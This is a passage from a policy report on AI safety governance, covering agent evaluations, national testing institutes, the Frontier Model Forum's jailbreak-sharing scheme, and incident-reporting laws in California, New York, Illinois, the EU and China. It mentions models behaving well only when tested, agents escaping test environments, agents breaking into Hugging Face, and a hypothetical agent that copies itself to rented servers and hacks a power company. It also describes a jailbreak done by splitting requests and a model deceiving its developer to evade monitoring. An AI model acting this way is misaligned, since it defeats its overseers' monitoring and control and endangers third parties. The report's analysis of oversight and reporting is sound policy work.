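The third exercise dealt with agents, and the teams cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. An agent takes many steps, so evaluators must decide how long it may work, which tools it gets and how many attempts count. These choices can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while a team that allows five and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the figures might think the second team had tested a far more dangerous model.

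Shared software removes some of this variation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing tool. The problem would become much more serious if governments wrote a test score into an agreement, for instance by promising to hold back any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. With the settings above, the same agent would pass in one country and fail in the other, even if neither government cheated.

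### China outside the network

China is not a member of the network of national institutes. Its nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025. The association brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them abroad. Some of these bodies test models themselves, but China has no single government institute equivalent to the British one. Guey and colleagues found that the network has admitted members based on shared values. A stronger Chinese institute would therefore not necessarily be admitted.

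The British and American institutes test Chinese models from the outside. In July 2026 they published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software weakness, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

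Such studies give London and Washington useful information about Chinese models, but they give Beijing no comparable information about unreleased American ones. CAISI's agreements are also meant to inform the US government about international AI competition, so Chinese officials could reasonably see its tests as a way to gather intelligence on a rival. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed in November would be a separate, bilateral arrangement.

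### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts take part in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

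The 2026 edition found that developers' risk management was still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and these differed in the risks they covered. The edition also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. More models could distinguish tests from real use, which is a particular problem for the institutes because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

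The report gives negotiators a common starting point, so they don't have to argue first about whether a risk is real, but it doesn't ensure that they draw the same conclusions. The United States backed the first edition but declined to endorse the second. A yearly survey also goes out of date quickly, and the February edition came out before that summer's agent break-ins.

### Does technical cooperation survive political change?

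Officials and researchers often defend this kind of work by arguing that engineers can keep cooperating when politicians fall out. Both institutes changed their mandates within a few months of each other, which provided a fair test of that claim.

In early 2025 Britain's Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and widened its work on cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI, while keeping its original focus on frontier models, according to the OECD. The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In a February 2026 update on the network, NIST (2026) said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

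Much of the cooperation continued. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, the United States stayed in the network, and the Kimi K3 study appeared more than a year after both institutes had changed their names. But the network's write-ups of its second and third joint exercises list nine members as participants, and the United States is not one of them.

In September 2026, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the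 company had declined to submit a model to the British testers.

The White House reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The article is a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph. Nothing public suggests that the two institutes had quarrelled. Officials above them made both decisions, and the goodwill between the technical teams made no difference during those 17 days.

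The claim holds for testing methods, but much less well for access to models. Neither government loses anything by sharing a testing guide, but an unreleased model that can find weaknesses in software has military and commercial value, and the US government treated it that way.

### What an institute cannot do

The US government restricted model releases in June 2026, but not through CAISI. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department, which includes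 CAISI, issued the order to Anthropic, but testing models and restricting them are separate powers within the department.

The British institute has no such authority behind it. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system a few weeks later but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law could require a test before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to submit a model that it sells only in the United States.

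The European Union is the exception in the network because its AI Office also enforces the AI Act. That power comes from European law and applies to the European market, and network membership does not extend it to anyone else. If the British institute found a dangerous ability in a model, no other member would have to restrict the model or even repeat the test.

Models with downloadable weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, are harder still. The American review before release applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.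 Both open models come from Chinese developers, which have no agreement with CAISI. If the gap holds, a government that keeps a closed model off the market because of its hacking ability gains perhaps half a year before a comparable model is free to download.

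## Voluntary sharing of incidents and threats among AI companies

An AI developer usually learns of a broken safeguard or a misbehaving agent before testing institutes do, because it monitors its model every day, while the institutes have access only for a limited time. Other developers could use that knowledge, because different models often share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text to defeat the safeguards of small open models and found that the same strings also worked, with varying success, on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents to an authority, but companies mostly decide for themselves whether to warn competitors.

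### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, now part of SpaceX, is not a member, and neither are any startups, according to the law and policy site Just Security. No Chinese company is a member either.

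All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that attackers can exploit. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
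- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

So far only the member companies receive this information. They may use it for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as testing their own models or improving the systems that detect misuse. The full agreement is not public, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

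The three categories suit attacks by outsiders better than accidents. If a company's own agent escapes a test environment and staff catch it in time, the company could describe this as a vulnerability or as evidence of autonomy, but no category is meant for near misses. Yet the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, because broad legal reporting duties would overwhelm authorities with minor reports and make companies more guarded. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to comply with those duties. The argument would be more convincing if they had published evidence that they tell one another about near misses.

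### From one company's discovery to another's safeguard

The Forum has not published a full account of any single exchange. A hypothetical one, which follows the rules it has made public, might go like this:

1. An analyst at company A notices that one customer is getting working attack code from a model that should refuse to write it. The customer splits the job into requests that each look harmless.
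2. A's engineers reproduce the trick and judge how serious it is. They could use the scale in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.
3. A's lawyers confirm that the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the agreement. They remove the customer's personal data and anything about A's prices or release plans.
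4. A sends the prompts and its rating to the other members through the Forum's confidential system.
5. Company B runs the prompts against its own models and finds that one of them also complies.
6. B trains its misuse detector on variations of the prompts, checks that ordinary programming requests still get through, and installs the new version.

B is not allowed to use the prompts to improve its model's hacking skills or to win A's customers. But A has no obvious way to check what B does with them, and nothing public suggests that B must fix its model or report back. The shared scale at least helps B decide what to fix first. The scale is preliminary and open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum has not yet established whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

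### What the members have shared

By February 2026, the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum reported that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not say how many exchanges there were or describe any specific repair, so its report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of the two ChatGPT Agent flaws that the American testing institute found.

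The best-documented exchange concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole warned Congress that this transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The exchange has a safety purpose, but it also protects the three companies' revenue. It shows that rivals can cooperate quickly against a common commercial threat, but it provides little evidence about whether they would admit an embarrassing accident.

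The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments.

### Why companies hold back

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. Sharing information about a model's capabilities could raise more concern. If one company tells another that its next model can help design a pathogen, and both then delay their releases, customers have to wait for both products and the delay may look like an agreement to limit supply. The law may therefore most discourage the kind of coordination that could matter most for extreme AI risk.

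A company can ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, but according to Just Security, the answer often takes months. The site also attributes the lack of a coordinated response to distillation to antitrust fears. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report if the companies share signs of copying but are afraid to act on them together, for instance by all refusing to serve the same customer.

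Trade secrets are a further obstacle, because a useful warning about a dangerous ability may reveal how strong an unreleased model is and roughly how its developer achieved this. The agreement restricts what recipients may do with such facts, but their engineers will still know them. Export controls can also apply to technical information. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on these controls and on antitrust law.

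Sharing a warning can expose both the sender and the recipient to liability. A written warning is proof that the sender knew about a flaw, which could help someone who later sues over it. It also puts the recipient on notice, so a recipient that does nothing may look negligent. Meserole also wanted clarity on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

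Even without legal risk, each company has a reason to let the others do the sharing. Suppose each of the six members finds one serious flaw a year. By warning the others, the finder loses 15 units in staff time and competitive advantage, and saves each recipient 10. If everyone shares, each company gains 5 × 10 − 15 = 35. A company that stays silent while the others share gains 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it repeats every year, so the others can cut off a member that never contributes. That threat works only if they can tell when a member is withholding, and a company that hides its findings looks the same as one that has found nothing.

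### Public reports and databases

Other voluntary routes are open to everyone, which avoids the problem of a closed club but limits what companies will put in them.

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Companies don't have to use it, and those that do must fill in only some of its 29 fields. The main fields record what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and what the AI system was doing. The OECD distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, so many near misses would count as hazards. If all countries used these fields, they could compare reports that they now collect in different forms.

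The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process asks AI developers to work towards sharing information on incidents. Developers can report how they follow the code by answering a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in 2025. The questions cover how companies assess risks, secure their models and manage incidents. The answers describe companies' procedures, and the OECD does not verify them. A company can explain in detail who would handle an incident without revealing whether it has had one.

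Public databases record individual events. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collect cases mostly from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that finds them automatically. These databases are useful for tracking harms that people notice, such as deepfake fraud or self-driving car crashes. They contain few near misses inside laboratories, because journalists seldom hear of them. The number of recorded cases may also rise because of more press coverage.

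Companies also publish their own, more detailed reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described how criminals with modest skills had used its model to develop and sell ransomware, and that November Google described malware that used AI models to write malicious functions during an attack. Any developer can read these reports, including those outside the Forum. Attackers can read them too, so companies leave out the details that a rival's engineers would most need. Companies also find it easier to report on criminals they caught than on misbehavior by their own agents, which OpenAI had to disclose after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

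### Promises in Seoul and in China

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not make safe enough. They also agreed to work towards sharing information. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research.

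The two lists are non-binding, and both cover testing, security and transparency. The Chinese list lacks Seoul's danger thresholds and the promise to hold a model back.

At least one company, Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, signed both sets of commitments. But neither set created a body to receive warnings or gave Zhipu's engineers a contact at OpenAI. Both groups can use public reports and databases, but the Forum's confidential channel serves only American companies, which have used it to detect copying by Chinese ones. No publicly known voluntary channel carries confidential incident reports between the two groups.

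The pledges of late 2026 have not filled this gap. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. All six are American, and xAI and Nvidia are outside the Forum. The six companies have since agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Outside auditors could provide some verification, but none of the dated commitments requires a company to warn another about an incident.

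In December, several American developers also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

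### What aviation did about near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, where analysts look for hazards, remove everything that could identify the reporter, and pass on urgent warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes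 or deliberate violations.

NASA has received more than two million reports through the scheme, but the evidence that it saves lives is indirect. According to the FAA, a voluntary safety programme with the airlines, together with new aircraft and regulations, cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Nobody knows how much of that reduction came from confidential reports. The reports also cannot measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to submit.

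The Forum points to aviation as a source of lessons for AI. In aviation, NASA collects reports as an intermediary with no stake in the industry, and this arrangement would be fairly easy to copy for AI. The Forum is also an intermediary, but the companies that would submit reports fund it.

Anonymity would be much harder to copy. Removing a pilot's name hides them among hundreds of thousands of others. If one of the Forum's six members receives an anonymous report from another, only five companies could have sent it, and a detail about the model's size or tools may narrow those to one. Airlines also lose little by revealing that a chart is confusing, whereas an AI company may give away a research lead by explaining how its agent escaped.

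The FAA can encourage pilots to report incidents by waiving penalties. AI developers need no licence to build a frontier model, so an authority has less to offer them in return for reports. The company also holds more of the knowledge than any one person does, and an engineer who reports a near miss without permission may be disclosing an employer's secrets. Legal protection could help such employees, but it would not make the company more willing to share.

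Aviation has compulsory reporting as well as voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents, and an independent federal board investigates. A pilot who voluntarily reports a near miss is adding to a record that would exist even if airlines volunteered nothing.

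## Laws that oblige AI developers to report incidents

Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents too. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents. The definitions in these laws leave out many events that a rival developer or a foreign government would want to know about.

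### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

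A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. It performed close to the leading American models at the time, so a compute threshold can miss a capable model trained with relatively little compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

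The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
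- evaded the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

A developer must report a critical safety incident, of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
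- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, developers must report an incident that has harmed no one only if it involved deception by the model. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. An agent's escape from a test environment would probably not qualify either if the agent hadn't deceived or hurt anyone. The law therefore covers few near misses, a gap that mattered in the agent break-ins of July 2026.

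The developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

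Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This is useful because companies often use a model internally before they release it. The summaries are due every three months, but a company may set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing.

These documents are exempt from California's public records law, so the public does not see them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that the report may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

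A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which gives some legal force to policies that used to be voluntary. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for them.

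### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost exactly the same definitions as California's law, including the four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's bill originally differed a good deal, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the amendment an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

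Both states give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it had not discovered the incident until its investigation ended. From January, a developer covered by all three laws will in practice have to decide within 72 hours whether an event qualifies, though it could still send California its report twelve days after the others.

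New York requires developers to report to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. The office can add reporting requirements without a new statute, for instance on what a company must disclose after an incident. Illinois requires developers to report to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Fines in both states reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

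Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirements for audits and published safety frameworks begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The audit checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which does not include the duty to report incidents. An auditor would therefore check whether a company has a procedure for identifying incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them all.

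CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Each of the three laws allows for a possible federal system by letting developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the rule is at least as strict and state officials have approved it. New York would still require a copy of every report.

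### The European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European rules require a report after a single death, even if it has no link to a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. This makes them much broader than the American rules for harm that has already happened.

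The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Of the act's reporting duties, this one matters most for extreme AI risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A separate duty covers high-risk systems, such as some used in credit and medicine. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only the duty for high-risk systems.

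The act requires reports on general-purpose models "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published by the European Commission (2025), fills that gap:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
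| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have more time to report a death than a stolen file, presumably because a quick warning can still contain a cyberattack. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as one "to report what is known", so companies need not wait for complete information. A company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

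The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. Companies share data about them only as background to a report on an actual serious incident.

The five-day category may include events that the act doesn't require companies to report. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and nothing else happened, the Code sets a deadline, but the company could argue that it had nothing to report because none of the harms in the act's definition had occurred. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

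Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer joined. Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only started on 2 August 2026. These powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, compared with at most $1 million in California for the same failure.

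### China's cyber incident rules

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to companies and public bodies that own, manage or provide services through networks in China, whether or not AI is involved. Operators must report any incident that falls in the top three of four grades of severity. An incident reaches the third grade if it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or a leak of personal data about more than a million people.

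Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the police and the authority that protects their sector within one hour, while most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. Existing laws set the penalties, which are heavier when late, missing or false reports lead to serious harm. Authorities may reduce or waive punishment for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported as required. Pilots in the United States have a similar incentive to report, but none of the three American state laws on AI has an equivalent.

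These rules require fast reporting but cover only some of the relevant incidents. They would apply to an AI agent that disabled a hospital's network, but not to a model that taught someone to grow a dangerous virus. China's 2023 measures on generative AI add a duty to report illegal content, which is also different from a duty to report a dangerous capability or a loss of control.

### The rules side by side

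| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same four kinds of incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million |
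| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same four kinds of incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
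| China, cyber incident rules | Cyber incident in the top three grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police, or provincial internet regulator | Set by existing laws |

Suppose again that an American company's agent copies itself onto rented servers in Guangdong, and that the three state laws are all in force. From those servers, the agent hacks into a power company and causes 10 million yuan in losses but no injuries.

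The power company has one hour to report the intrusion. It knows that the attack came from a rented server but may not know that AI was involved. In the United States, whether the AI developer must report depends on how the agent got out. If the agent used deception to get past its developer's monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If the agent used a password left in a file, the developer may not have to tell any of the three states. The developer should tell the AI Office within five days if it sells the model in Europe and follows the Code.

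Chinese officials would therefore probably receive the first compulsory report, about a hacked power company, and American officials might later receive one about a misbehaving model. Both reports would be about the same event, but nobody would be required to compare them.

### Reaching developers abroad

A government can regulate a foreign company most easily when that company wants access to its market. The AI Act uses this advantage by applying its rules to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model if its provider does not comply.

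New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit, so on paper it applies to any company in the world that trains a large enough model. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's narrower wording may make its law more likely to survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade beyond their borders.

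Regulators who rely on market access have much less control over a developer that gives its model away. A laboratory in Hangzhou could upload its weights for free and have no office, staff or bank account in California. The state's attorney general could sue it but would struggle to collect a fine. If the laboratory had less than $500 million in revenue, SB 53's fines would not apply to it. European officials have a related difficulty with models that a company keeps for its own use abroad, since duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on a model reaching the European market.

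### Why warnings can stop at the border

None of these laws obliges the authority that receives a report to tell another country. In California, Cal OES and the attorney general "may" pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, and Illinois's list is nearly identical. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator, but the office can choose not to share them.

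The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have an agreement to protect it. Under China's rules, reports go up through Chinese authorities, and there is no duty to inform anyone abroad.

Incident-reporting laws bind companies, while a duty owed to another government normally comes from a treaty, as it does for nuclear accidents. American states also have little freedom to deal with other governments themselves, because the Constitution leaves foreign relations largely to the federal government. A warning from California would probably have to go through the federal government before it reached China or the European Union.

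Legislators also wanted to protect confidential information. California and Illinois require officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report, even within the United States. But a warning about an active threat could leave out most of the sensitive detail and give little more than the server addresses.

### What 24 countries have in place

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2026, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. About a quarter of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. By contrast, about two thirds had them for monitoring risks.

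The researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country against public information up to 31 August 2026, then used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. To reach the top two tiers for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one real incident that officials received or handled since 2024. Covering near misses can help a country reach the top tier but is not required.

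Requiring a published record is a sensible test of whether a law is applied in practice, but it penalises confidential systems. A country whose officials handle every report well but publish nothing would miss the top two tiers. The study also excludes general cybersecurity rules, so China's one-hour reporting deadline does not count.

Other choices make coverage look wider than it is. The researchers count EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, and they can credit a whole country with the law of a single state. Qiao and colleagues caution that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it, and that the results do not apply to countries outside the sample. The one-quarter figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the share of these governments that can publicly show a working system, and most of those systems were not designed for extreme AI risk.

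### California's plans for mandatory standards

SB 53 relies on companies to describe their own risks, and its supporters see this as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose how well these work, and public bodies check the claims.

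So far, the law relies much more on developers' honesty than on verification. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no explicit power to inspect a developer's systems or demand its logs. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger or a violation, which may be the best check on a company that fails to report an incident. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the paper have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

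Eight days after that report, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go considerably further. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

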